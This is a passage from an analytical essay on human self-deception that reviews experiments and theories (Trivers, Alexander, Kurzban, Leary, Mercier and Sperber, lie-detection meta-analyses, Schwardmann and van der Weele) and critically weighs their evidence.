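If the students had changed their minds at random, they would have confirmed and contradicted their guesses equally often. When each student's answers were analyzed separately, 73% of the students with the bonus for guesses showed a statistically significant bias, compared with 53% of the others.

Moderate self-deception seemed to work best. Students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses gained the most confidence after a confirming answer. The most biased students confirmed 76% on average and gained no confidence, perhaps because nobody can consistently guess coin tosses correctly three times out of four. Their accuracy also fell from 66.2% to 62.8%. They gave their confirming answers unusually fast, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take as a sign that these students were suppressing the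 evidence. But a student who had lost interest and pressed the same key twice would also be fast. Carelessness is a weaker explanation for the rise in confidence among the moderately biased students.

Trivers expected self-deception to be moderate because other people would not believe wild exaggerations. These students had nobody to persuade about each character, yet the benefit still peaked at a moderate level. A modest bias is therefore weak evidence for the interpersonal hypothesis, since people may also find their own exaggerations hard to believe.

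Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also differ from Trivers on why people do not know their own motives. In Trivers's theory, this ignorance helps people deceive others, and it need not trouble them. In the self-signalling model, people worry about what they are like, so their actions matter to them as evidence. A long project requires some reward before the final result, and a person who could reward herself for good intentions alone might never do the work. It is safer if the process that gives the reward has access only to what she has done. Self-deception is then a by-product of this arrangement. If this is correct, Pinker's division between an informed part and an ignorant part could be useful even to a mind with no one else to deceive.

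### How quickly does reality correct the error?

The students with the Korean characters received no feedback until the end. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when people repeatedly learn the truth. In their first study, 71 people took four ten-question trivia tests and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. One group had the answers at the bottom of the first test, and its members were told they could check their answers but should do their own work. This group reported an average of 7.89 correct answers, compared with 4.51 in the control group. Before each later test, participants looked through the questions and predicted their score, so those who had cheated could see that the answers were no longer there.

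A second study, with 148 people, followed the same procedure except that the answers group also had the answers to Test 3. The table shows how much people overestimated their next score. Negative numbers are underestimates.

| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, answers on Test 1 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| First study, control group | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Second study, answers on Tests 1 and 3 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0.47 |
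| Second study, control group | −0.37 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

In the first study, the error fell by about two-thirds after two honest scores. Chance and colleagues conclude that the self-deception had gone by Test 4 because the remaining error was not statistically significant, but with only 36 people in the group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. People who scored higher on Paulhus's self-deceptive enhancement scale overestimated their second score more, with a correlation of 0.40 in the answers group. Impression management scores were not significantly related to overestimation, which suggests that people were not just trying to impress the experimenters.

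The evidence that the error came back is weaker. In the second study, people who cheated again overestimated their last score by a statistically significant 0.47 points. But people in the first study, who had cheated only once, overestimated theirs by 0.42 points, and the second study was larger, so it was better able to detect an error of about that size. The comparison with the control groups gives more support, since the difference was 0.56 points in the second study and 0.25 in the first. A group in the second study that cheated only once would have helped to show whether cheating again brought the error back.

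The second study also suggests that the cheaters partly knew that the answers raised their scores. After scoring 5.55 on Test 2, they saw that Test 3 came with answers and predicted they would score 6.95. They expected the answers to help, but did not fully allow for this when they predicted how they would score without answers.

This failure may occur without any wish to feel clever, because people may start from their last score and correct it too little. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 47 Chinese students, who judged which half of a rectangle contained more dots. Students who had seen answers estimated on average that they got 6.57 out of 10, and predicted 33.81 out of 50 on the next test. The others estimated 5.46 and predicted 27.00. Both groups actually got only about 20 out of 50. Both predictions were close to five times the estimate, so the students may have scaled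 up the score they thought they had. In a second experiment, the groups' predictions no longer differed significantly when students received negative feedback after the first test.

Chance and colleagues suggest also asking people to predict other people's scores. If people were equally optimistic about a stranger who had used the answers, their error would not be self-flattery. Independent tests are especially valuable here because two of the researchers, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, also co-wrote a different paper on honesty, which its journal retracted in 2021 over fabricated data. The retraction does not show that anything is wrong with these experiments.

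People's actual ability seems to limit their self-image even before they get honest feedback. The cheaters in the first study had just reported 7.89 correct answers, but they predicted only 6.28 for the next test. Clear scores then brought their predictions closer to the truth within two rounds. Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid such scores. A student who cheats in one course can choose an easier one next, and a manager can ask for feedback only from colleagues who like him. The experiments probably overstate how quickly people correct their self-image in ordinary life, because participants had to take and mark every test.

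## Is the self-image made mainly for other people?

The theories so far explain why a person's self-image contains flattering errors. Some psychologists and biologists go further and argue that people have a self-image they can put into words mainly because others judge them. If so, even the accurate parts of it exist largely for the sake of reputation. But supporters of this idea propose different mechanisms, several of which would work badly if the self-image were too flattering.

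### Seeing oneself from outside

In *The Biology of Moral Systems*, the biologist Richard Alexander (1987) traces self-awareness to life in large groups. He argues that early humans needed big, cooperative groups to defend themselves against their main threat, other humans. Within a group, much of the benefit of a good deed came from onlookers. Someone who shared her food might get nothing back from the person she fed, but a third person who saw it might later choose her as a partner. Alexander calls this indirect reciprocity.

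Pleasure and pain are poor guides to behaviour when reputation matters, because giving food away hurts now but may bring benefits later, while eating it all is pleasant but may ruin a reputation. Alexander proposes that consciousness evolved to override these immediate feelings by letting people rehearse what might happen next. He describes self-awareness as a way of "seeing ourselves as others see us", which helps people change what others see.

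Like Trivers, Alexander describes a contest between deception and detection, but in his version people mainly compete to seem generous and honest. They eventually lose conscious access to motives that help them but would harm them if known, especially motives that others keep asking about. Visibly calculating the return on every favour drives partners away, so people benefit from sincerely believing that they are not selfish. Alexander expects people to be conscious of interests they share with some members of the group but not others, and partly unaware of interests that are theirs alone.

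He offers all this as speculation, and some of it is hard to test. For example, he suggests that people resist evolutionary explanations of their behaviour partly because accepting them would be like admitting to egoism. People's reactions to the theory can't count as evidence for it if agreement and disagreement both fit.

Alexander's account also implies that people should know their own reputations fairly well, even if they are wrong about their motives. A job candidate who comes across as timid, for example, has to know this if she wants to seem confident. A self-image may not serve its owner at all. Alexander points out that once people had self-images, others could benefit from manipulating those images, and he thinks parents do this most.

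### A press secretary

Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis, in *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), start from Kurzban's view that the mind is modular, meaning that it is made up of specialised systems. They propose that one of these systems works like a government's press secretary. This system maintains the most favourable account of the person that listeners will accept, but does not make decisions. A press secretary who has never heard about the president's secret meeting can deny it without lying, so it may be useful if awkward facts held in other systems do not reach this one.

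This arrangement would reduce the harm that false beliefs do. In his review of Trivers's *The Folly of Fools*, Kurzban (2012) considers a man who wrongly thinks a woman is interested in him. Trivers suggested that such men succeed more often because they persist. Kurzban replies that such a man will also stay too long when a better prospect arrives. Like Pinker, he thinks it would be better to make the man more willing to take long shots than to give him false beliefs. If only the talking system held the false belief, the man could boast about his chances and still know when to leave.

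On the press-secretary account, people should act on better information than they express, distort most where listeners can't check, and avoid learning facts that would oblige them to do something. Overconfident stock traders are a problem for the first prediction. They lose their own money, so in their case at least, the flattering self-image seems to reach the systems that make decisions. The talking system may also be ignorant simply because no part of the brain has access to everything that happens in the others, and much of what the talking system doesn't know is not embarrassing.

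### A gauge of acceptance

In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem*, the psychologist Mark Leary (1999) argues that self-esteem is a gauge, which he calls the sociometer, of how much other people value their relationship with a person. Early humans were more likely to survive and have children if they belonged to a group, so they needed a warning when others began to lose interest in them. Criticism or rejection lowers self-esteem, which draws attention to the problem and prompts the person to fix it.

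A self-image made mainly for other people would explain why events affect self-esteem much more when other people know about them. If self-esteem depended only on a person's own judgment, singing badly alone would lower it as much as singing badly at a wedding. The same idea would explain why people's self-esteem depends most on qualities they think matter to those close to them.

*Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues, 2016) finds good evidence in earlier research for the theory's claim that self-esteem rises and falls with acceptance, but mixed evidence for its claim that a fall prompts people to try to regain acceptance. People who have been left out express more interest in making friends and conform more to group opinion. But they also disparage the people who excluded them, become less willing to help others and behave more aggressively, all of which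 is unlikely to help them regain acceptance.

Mahadevan and colleagues propose a "hierometer" that tracks status instead. They argue that people with high status can risk competing hard, while people with low status do better to back down. Results from their two large surveys consistently fitted this theory but only partly fitted Leary's. Because the surveys measured everything at one time, they can't show whether status raises self-esteem or the reverse. Leary says that no direct evidence shows self-esteem causing anything. Later research makes that claim doubtful. *Temporal associations between depressive symptoms, self-esteem, and satisfaction with family life* cites a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies that linked self-esteem and relationship satisfaction in both directions.

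Either gauge has to be fairly accurate to be useful. A woman whose self-esteem stayed high while her friends drifted away would get no warning, and a man who overrated his status would start contests he was going to lose. If anything, a gauge of acceptance should err towards false alarms, because an unnecessary apology usually does less harm than losing a friend. Leary's theory explains why people care so much about what others think of them, but not why they rate themselves too highly.

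### The symbolic self

Constantine Sedikides and John Skowronski try to explain why the self-image is flattering. They study the "symbolic self", the ability to think about oneself as an object and remember the results. Sedikides, Skowronski and Dunbar (2006), in *When and Why Did the Human Self Evolve?*, argue that this ability developed as groups grew larger. People had to follow shifting alliances, detect cheats and find suitable partners, so they needed to know both what they were like and how they appeared to others. The three researchers think a rudimentary symbolic self appeared in late *Homo erectus*, whereas Leary and a colleague put its origin only 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. Both sides rely on tools, pigments and burials, which are very indirect evidence of what people thought about themselves.

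According to Sedikides and colleagues, selection gave people several motives for learning about themselves. One group leads people to protect and enhance their self-image, another to seek the truth about themselves and improve, and a third to keep their self-image stable. In their view, the first group dominates. A person who thinks well of herself is more cheerful and persistent, and others are more likely to want her as a mate, an ally or a leader.

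The view that the self-image is made mainly for other people also predicts when self-enhancing motives will give way. People will accept accurate criticism of a skill they can improve, but reject it if they think the skill is fixed. They will be modest in front of people who know their record. These predictions are usefully specific, though someone who cared only about her own mood might also prefer not to hear about faults she can't change.

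Many of the benefits the theory lists, such as better health, optimism and perseverance, would help a person even if no one were watching, so the theory is less purely social than it first seems. High self-regard may also be a result of high rank rather than a cause of it, since people who do well in a group have good reason to think well of themselves.

### Reasons as self-defence

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) apply the social view to reasoning in *Why do humans reason?* They note that reasoning often leads people to false conclusions and poor decisions, which is odd if it evolved to prevent them. They propose that its function is to produce and evaluate arguments intended to persuade. Mercier and Sperber (2019) add that people also give reasons to justify what they do, and treat solitary reasoning as derived from this social use. For example, to keep the host from thinking she was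 bored, a guest who leaves a party early explains that she has a train to catch.

If reasoning has this function, people should look mainly for reasons on their own side. According to a Times Higher Education review of *The Enigma of Reason*, people are lazy and biased about their own reasons but demanding about other people's, so each can present a case and leave the others to find its flaws. This prediction has led to experiments with debaters. It also implies that a one-sided account of oneself may do little harm in conversation, where somebody is likely to object, but more in a diary.

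Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument, but says people later came to use it for reflection and important decisions. Someone deciding whether to take a job needs reasons that are true as well as ones that will sound good to her parents. Once reasoning affected such decisions, selection could have improved its accuracy, whatever its original function.

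### Inventing reasons

People invent reasons for their own conduct and believe them, which psychologists call confabulation. Some striking examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which could speak, and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, which could not. When he chose matching pictures with each hand, his right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel.

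P.S. had chosen the shovel to match a snow scene shown only to his right hemisphere, but his left hemisphere produced his spoken answers. When the experimenters asked him about his choices, he immediately said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He did not say that he was guessing. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of the person's behaviour using whatever information is available.

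Healthy people make similar mistakes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when the experimenters asked. The last pair they handled may really have felt softer to them, so what they said wasn't necessarily all false, but they did not know why it felt that way.

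Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%.

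Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Participants' reasons for swapped faces were about as detailed, emotional and certain as their reasons for faces they had really chosen. A few may have noticed the swap and been too polite to object, but that is unlikely to explain most of the results, since many participants were surprised to learn about the trick.

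The effect also occurs with opinions that affect a person's reputation. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg surveyed 160 people about their moral attitudes. A trick clipboard reversed the meaning of two statements that each participant had already rated. When participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer on at least one.

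These experiments show that people can be badly wrong about why they did something without knowing it, but not that selection made them wrong in order to flatter or persuade. P.S. gained nothing by saying that his shovel was for chickens rather than snow. The shoppers cited quality, which is a respectable reason, but it is also what anyone would guess if asked why someone had picked a pair of stockings.

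Another experiment in Nisbett and Wilson's paper suggests that people do guess. Students read about a job applicant called Jill and then judged what she was like. Some read that she was attractive, for instance, or that she had spilled coffee during the interview. They then said how much each fact had influenced them. Other students, who had not read her file, guessed how such facts would influence a person's judgement. The two groups' answers were very similar, and neither matched the facts' actual influence, except on judgements of Jill's intelligence. The second group had not judged Jill and so had no judgements to defend, which means a wish to look good can't explain their answers. Both groups were probably using the same common-sense ideas about what affects people.

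A mind that needs to predict other people will have many ideas about why people act as they do, and it may apply them to itself when it has no better information. Confabulation would then be a by-product. The social theories can also accommodate the results, because someone who quickly gives a plausible reason seems more reliable than someone who gives none. But these theories have more trouble explaining why people would defend the opposite of their own position after being misquoted, since that makes them poor advocates for themselves.

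Explanations that err in the person's favour, especially when the truth is damaging, would be better evidence for a flattering function. Carlson and colleagues found errors of this kind in people's memories of how generous they had been. But that result shows only a motive to think well of oneself, not that the motive evolved to impress others.

### The case for accuracy

Self-models that control behaviour, such as the brain's estimate of where the limbs are, have to be roughly right. So do many beliefs about ability, because people rely on estimates of their own strength when they decide whether to jump a stream, carry a child or take on a rival. Sedikides and colleagues think flattering motives dominate, but they also describe benefits of accuracy. People who know their skills can spend their time on work that suits them, practise what they do badly, and avoid conflicts with those they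 can't beat.

Accuracy also helps when people work together. Suppose two hunters share their catch equally. One drives the deer and the other shoots it, and they eat only if both succeed. The table gives invented chances of success.

| | Driving | Shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 30% |
| Ben | 50% | 60% |

If both describe themselves honestly, Anna drives and Ben shoots, and they succeed 48% of the time. If Anna persuades them both that she is the better shot, they swap roles and succeed only 15% of the time. A deer yields 20 kilograms of meat, so Anna's average share falls from 4.8 kilograms to 1.5. She gains by exaggerating only if she values the prestige of shooting more than 3.3 kilograms of meat, and perhaps not even then, since Ben will see her miss.

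Honest self-description also helps partners predict each other. Philosophy Now's *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber* quotes the book's claim that people exchange reasons "to establish reputations and coordinate expectations". A person who says she left a meeting because she can't stand shouting tells her colleagues what to expect next time. If her stated reasons had no connection with what she later did, her colleagues would soon ignore them. Alexander also thinks that people would rather deal, in the long run, with someone who keeps the rules and admits to self-interest than with a cheat.

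A self-image can come from other people without serving to deceive them. Edwardes argues in *The Origins of Self* that self-awareness arose because humans share their models of one another. Each person hears how others see her and builds a model of herself in response. That model may be wrong, but nothing in this process favours errors that make her look good.

The strength of the argument from cooperation depends on how much people's interests overlap. Alexander says that a fully committed couple need to keep almost no secrets from each other, and that secrecy grows as their interests diverge. Anna and Ben both want to catch the deer, but if they had to negotiate over the meat, each would gain by believing that he or she had done most of the work. We might therefore expect people to be fairly accurate about skills that are soon tested when they work together, and less accurate about their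 motives and how much they deserve. But we would also expect more errors where feedback is poor, so this pattern alone would not show that selection favoured the errors.

### Simplified or self-serving?

A self-model can be wrong without being flattering. A simplified self-model leaves out or distorts details that its user doesn't need, while a self-serving one does so because the truth is unfavourable. A map of an underground railway is simplified. It straightens the lines and evens out the distances because passengers mainly need to know the order of the stations. An estate agent's map that moves a flat closer to the park is self-serving. Graziano's attention schema, if the brain contains one, is simplified in the way the railway map is.

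Kurzban thinks Trivers's examples sometimes blur the difference between self-deception and other kinds of bias or error. Young children prefer to play with members of their own group, which is a bias, but it is hard to say what truth they are hiding from themselves. The pilot of Air Florida Flight 90 underestimated the danger from ice on the wings, but an overoptimistic judgement need not be self-deception, and fooling someone else would not have helped him.

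One way to tell a simplification from a self-serving error is to change which answer is favourable. A simplification should stay the same, while a self-serving error should change direction. In Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment, the time most people kept their arm in the water shifted towards whichever result was good news. When P.S. explained why he had chosen the shovel, no answer was more favourable to him than another.

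A statement can be both simplified and self-serving. A job candidate who says she is good with people has reduced years of meetings, favours and quarrels to a few words, as anyone would have to. Her summary is also self-serving if she left out the quarrels because they were unflattering, and would have mentioned them when describing a colleague with the same record.

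## Does behaviour give liars away?

The interpersonal hypothesis assumes that people who lie knowingly behave differently from people who tell the truth, and that listeners can notice the difference. Otherwise, someone who believes her own exaggeration would be no less likely to be caught than someone who knows she is exaggerating. Psychologists have tested both assumptions in hundreds of experiments, and the results do not fit Trivers's hypothesis well.

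### How well people detect lies

In a typical experiment, 16 people each lie or tell the truth for just under a minute, and about 40 others judge whether each person lied. Half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They tended to believe people, so they recognised 61.3% of the truths but only 47.6% of the lies.

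In 19 studies, police officers, judges, job interviewers and other supposed experts were no better than ordinary people at telling whether the same statements were lies. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele also tried to train some listeners to detect lies better, but the training did not work.

Judges who saw only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, hardly better than chance, while those who also heard the speaker reached 54%. In the few experiments that tested written transcripts, readers beat people watching silent video and did about as well as people who could see and hear the speaker. Liars therefore seem to give themselves away only slightly, and mostly through their words, so the shifty eyes and sweaty palms on Trivers's list would help a listener very little.

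### How strong are the cues?

Listeners might do badly because they look for the wrong signs. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018) points out that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues checked such beliefs against 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues differed between liars and truth-tellers. Most of the cues had no clear link with lying, and the rest were generally weak. Liars were less forthcoming and seemed more tense. Their stories were less convincing and contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as admitting they had forgotten something.

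Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared the cues people use to detect lies with the cues that indicate lying. They concluded that people seldom rely on the wrong cues, and fail mainly because the right ones are weak. They also found that judgements of lying correlated strongly (0.59) with an impression of incompetence. This gives Trivers and von Hippel some support. A job candidate who sincerely overrates herself may seem more honest because she seems more capable, even if lying would have left no trace in her behaviour, though a good actor could get the same benefit without believing anything false.

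The cues may be even weaker than these figures suggest. Researchers are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and small studies usually get striking results only by overestimating an effect. Timothy Luke's *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) used simulations to show that this process could greatly exaggerate many reported cues. He concluded that the existing studies can't establish whether any particular cue is real.

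### What is sincerity worth?

One objection is that if strangers can barely detect lies, ancestral liars had little reason to hide the truth from themselves. In the experiments, judges disbelieved 47.6% of lies and 38.7% of truths. Someone who believed her false claim, and was therefore as convincing as a truth-teller, would lower her chance of being disbelieved by only about 9 percentage points.

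In the earlier invented job interview, a false belief had to lower the candidate's chance of detection by about 13 percentage points to do her more good than harm. If detection is already near chance, believing cannot lower it that much, so she would do better to lie. Believing would be better if the prize and penalty together were worth more than about 22 instead of 15, or if the harm from the false belief were less than about 1.3 instead of 2. Near-chance detection therefore limits the hypothesis, without refuting it, to claims where a lot is at stake or where being wrong about oneself does little harm.

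Even 8.9 points may be an overestimate. A self-deceived candidate who says she led a project still has no real memories of leading it, so her answers may lack detail.

### Higher stakes

Most lies told in laboratory studies have low stakes. A student who fails to convince a stranger that she enjoyed a film loses nothing, whereas an ancestor who failed to hide a theft of food from his group might have lost his allies. Perhaps behaviour gives liars away more often when the stakes are high.

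The evidence gives this reply limited support. In twenty studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges distinguished lies from truths slightly better when speakers were more motivated, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Bond and DePaulo found no such difference when they compared studies of motivated speakers with studies of unmotivated ones. They also report that detection stays within a few points of chance for high-stakes lies. Experimenters cannot ethically threaten people with exile or death, so it remains partly open whether stakes that high would make lies easier to detect.

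Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked, whether or not they were lying. Judges watching silent video believed 54.4% of unmotivated speakers but only 46.8% of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who are afraid of being disbelieved look more like the stereotype of a liar. If so, a candidate who believes she is the best person for the job, and badly needs it, may look as nervous as one who is lying. Self-deception would help only if it also made her less afraid that the interviewer would doubt her.

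### Audiences who know the speaker

Human ancestors seldom had to convince strangers in under a minute. They lived with their listeners, who could ask questions and come back to the subject next week. In Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Trivers makes the related point that people who meet rarely or anonymously can't compare a speaker's behaviour with how he normally behaves. A listener who doesn't know the speaker can't tell, for example, whether a long pause is unusual for him.

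Some exposure to a speaker helps. In 21 comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who had not. A few minutes of video is far less exposure than twenty years of living in the same camp. But familiarity also made judges more trusting, and Bond and DePaulo mention studies in which long-term acquaintances also did little better than chance.

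Questioning should make lying harder, because the liar has to improvise, and judges do find unprepared lies somewhat easier to detect than prepared ones. However, people who talked to the speaker detected lies no better than people who watched the conversation, and they were more inclined to believe what they heard, perhaps because it is unpleasant to suspect someone while talking to them. The experiments did not include determined cross-examination or give judges time to check anything, so they leave out much of what a suspicious neighbour could do.

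Familiarity is the most plausible argument for stronger ancestral detection, because a small advantage in each conversation could add up over hundreds of them.

### Has self-deception already hidden the evidence?

Listeners may detect few lies today because selection has already made human deceivers so good. Similarly, birds seldom spot stick insects, but that doesn't show that birds never hunted them. Bond and DePaulo suggest that liars and detectors may have reached an equilibrium. If detectors were much better, few people would try to lie, and if liars were much better, people would tell the truth less often.

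In *It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argues that people who are blind to their own deceit probably lose some insight into other people's. He presents this as a cost of self-deception that von Hippel and Trivers overlooked, but it would also help to explain why listeners are so bad at detecting lies.

Neither argument fits the experiments very well. Most of the liars in them knew they were lying, because the experimenter had asked them to lie. If self-deception evolved to hide the signs of conscious lying, these liars should show those signs. Humphrey's argument could explain why listeners miss the signs, but not why researchers who measure behaviour directly also find so little evidence of them.

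A milder kind of self-deception might explain the weak cues. Bond and DePaulo argue that people judge other people's lies harshly but easily excuse their own, and rarely think of them as lies. Someone who knows her story is false but regards it as harmless tact has deceived herself only about her conduct, so she has little guilt to show. Students who lie in an experiment have an even better excuse, since they are following instructions.

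The equilibrium argument is hard to test because no population of humans without self-deception exists for comparison. It also fits opposite results, since supporters could explain good lie detection as the reason self-deception evolved and poor lie detection as the result of self-deception working. The argument shows that poor detection today is compatible with strong selection in the past, but it provides no evidence that such selection occurred.

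### How lies come to light

Levine's truth-default theory offers a different explanation. In this theory, people normally believe what they hear, either because the possibility of a lie does not occur to them or because they have too little evidence of one. They become suspicious when prompted by something such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from a friend.

This trust is usually sensible, because most people lie only when the truth would stop them from getting what they want. If nine statements in ten are true, a listener who believed everything would be right 90% of the time, while one who judged each statement as accurately as the people in Bond and DePaulo's experiments would be right about 60% of the time.

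Trusting people still discover lies, but mostly later. Bond and DePaulo describe research in which Levine and colleagues asked people how they had found out about a lie. People rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had usually learned the truth days, weeks or months afterwards, from physical evidence or other people. The method misses lies that nobody discovered, and people may forget small lies they saw through at once. But the finding fits the laboratory results and suggests that gossip and evidence could have made expert face-reading unnecessary.

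Self-deception gives no protection against a listener who checks the facts, and it may make a job candidate easier to catch. A liar knows which claims are false, so she can keep them vague and avoid making them in front of people who know better. A candidate who believes her own false claims may tell the interviewer to phone the testing company to confirm them.

A candidate who deceives herself may fare better than a liar once the interviewer finds out that her claim is false. In one study that Bond and DePaulo cite, students rated the desirability of 555 personality traits, and being a liar ranked last. A person who can show that she was honestly mistaken avoids a serious penalty. But accusers who can't detect lies from behaviour can't recognise sincerity from it either, so they would have to rely on evidence of what she knew. A candidate who never opened the letter with her results has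 a better defence than one who read it and forgot what it said. If softer punishment was an important benefit of self-deception, selection should have favoured avoiding unwelcome facts over forgetting them.

### Does believing take less effort than lying?

Self-deception might still be useful if it made deceiving others less tiring. In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (2019), Jian, Zhang and colleagues tried to test this with 83 students in China. They told the students that a general knowledge test measured intelligence and offered a bonus for scores in the top 20%. At the end, the students rated how demanding and frustrating the work had been, on a scale up to 100.

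| Group | First test | Second test | Average workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Answers visible | Marked their own work, knowing that nobody would check it | 62.0 |
| Self-deception | Answers visible | Predicted their score, then took the test without answers | 33.8 |
| Control | No answers | Predicted their score, then took the test without answers | 28.6 |

Jian and colleagues conclude that self-deception takes less effort than deception, but their two groups did different tasks. The deception group had to mark a test and decide whether to cheat, which could be more demanding than making a prediction even for someone who stayed honest. The paper doesn't report how many of them cheated. The researchers also noticed stronger mood swings in this group, which could have raised its frustration ratings. The self-deception group only made optimistic predictions and didn't have to tell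 anyone a false story. Its members may have been optimistic because they failed to allow for the missing answers.

The paper also reports a value of 11.29 for the statistic that compares the three groups, but its averages and spreads imply about 105.

In a second experiment, 100 students learned 60 words and prepared to hide half of them from either a teacher or another student. Those who expected to deceive a teacher wrote down fewer of the secret words when they had to respond quickly, 5.4 against 7.4, and recovered more of them once they no longer had to deceive anyone. Jian and colleagues infer that these students had temporarily hidden the words from themselves, because a teacher is more likely to catch a liar. But the students may just have been more careful not to write down words they meant to keep from a teacher. The students deceiving a teacher also reported a lower workload than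 the others, 33.8 against 57.5, although the paper at one point describes it as higher.

A third experiment suggests that mental effort can increase overconfidence. Among students who had seen answers on a first test, those memorising 12 different numbers overestimated their next score by 47 points on average, compared with 31 for those with an easier memory task. The students with the harder task may have deceived themselves to save effort, as Jian and colleagues propose, or they may have had less attention left to correct a first guess.

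Some lies take very little effort. Bond and DePaulo point out that a stock excuse can be easier to produce than a scrupulously accurate answer. To test whether believing a false claim makes it easier to tell, researchers would need to have all speakers make the same false claim to the same kind of listener, and vary only whether they believed it.

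## Do people deceive themselves in order to persuade, and does it work?

If self-deception evolved because it helps people persuade others, people who stand to gain by persuading someone should come to hold more favourable beliefs in private, and those beliefs should make them more convincing. Either prediction could be true without the other. A speaker might talk herself into a view without persuading anyone, and confident people might impress others without having adjusted their confidence to suit an audience.

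In 2011, von Hippel and Trivers acknowledged that nobody had tested whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others. Van der Weele and Schwardmann recall in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser* that each began designing such a test before they worked together. To distinguish belief from boasting, researchers have to ask people in private and reward truthful answers.

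### Private beliefs before an interview

*Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, reports an experiment on whether people deceive themselves in order to persuade. At a laboratory in Munich, 288 people had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and a computer ranked each person within a group of four. Half of the participants, the contestants, then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. The other half were not told about the meetings.

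All the participants then privately stated the chance that they had finished in the top two of their group. They could win €3 under a rule that made it best to state what they believed. The computer drew a random percentage, and if this was higher than the chance a participant had stated, she played a lottery with those odds of winning the €3. Otherwise, she won the €3 if she really was in the top two. Someone who thought her chance was 50% but said 70% would miss out on better odds in the lottery whenever the computer drew a number in between.

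| Average stated chance of being in the top two | Expected to persuade employers | Did not expect to |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 288 people | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Follow-up, 400 people | 60.8% | 54.4% |

The first result was fragile. If the prospect of persuading employers had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20 (P = 0.049). The difference is no longer statistically significant without one person in the comparison group, who put her chance of being in the top two at only 5%. Schwardmann and van der Weele defend keeping her because she really was outside the top two and their theory predicts that such realism will be rarer among contestants. The follow-up is stronger evidence, since the difference was larger, the sample was larger, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference that size (P = 0.006).

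Two people in every group of four finish in the top two, so accurate estimates of the chance of doing so would average 50%. Contestants who did not expect to persuade anyone still overestimated their chances, by 7.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 4.4 in the follow-up. The motive to persuade therefore accounts for only part of their overconfidence. The rest might be a fixed habit of self-flattery or have nothing to do with other people.

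The bet paid best for honest answers, but only by a little. For someone whose real chance was 50%, saying 62.0% instead of 57.8% would lower her expected winnings by about one cent. Contestants might therefore have stated a flattering number as rehearsal, without quite believing it. In the follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for several other motives, including wanting to seem consistent to the experimenter, wanting to feel less guilty about lying, and enjoying the prospect of a good result. They found no evidence for any of these, but some suggestive evidence that people inflated their beliefs to persuade.

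### Confidence by luck of the draw

The second stage tested whether confidence persuades. Each contestant first received a hint about her result, in the form of a ball the computer drew from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for contestants in the top two, and the reverse for the others. Contestants knew this, so a black ball was good news, but about one in four should have drawn the misleading colour. All contestants then privately stated their chances again.

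The people who had not known about the meetings became the employers. Each employer sat opposite four contestants in turn. Each contestant said one sentence giving the percentage chance that she was in the top two, and she could name any number. The employer had a few seconds to study her face and posture, then estimated her real chance and could win €10 for judging well.

Comparing confident contestants with unconfident ones would not show whether confidence had won over the employers, because confident people might also be better looking or more outgoing, and many of them had done better on the puzzles. Drawing the balls at random avoids this problem. Suppose two contestants both finished outside the top two, and one drew a red ball while the other drew a misleading black one. Only luck determined which of them got the good news, so if employers consistently rate people like the second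 more highly, the ball must be the cause.

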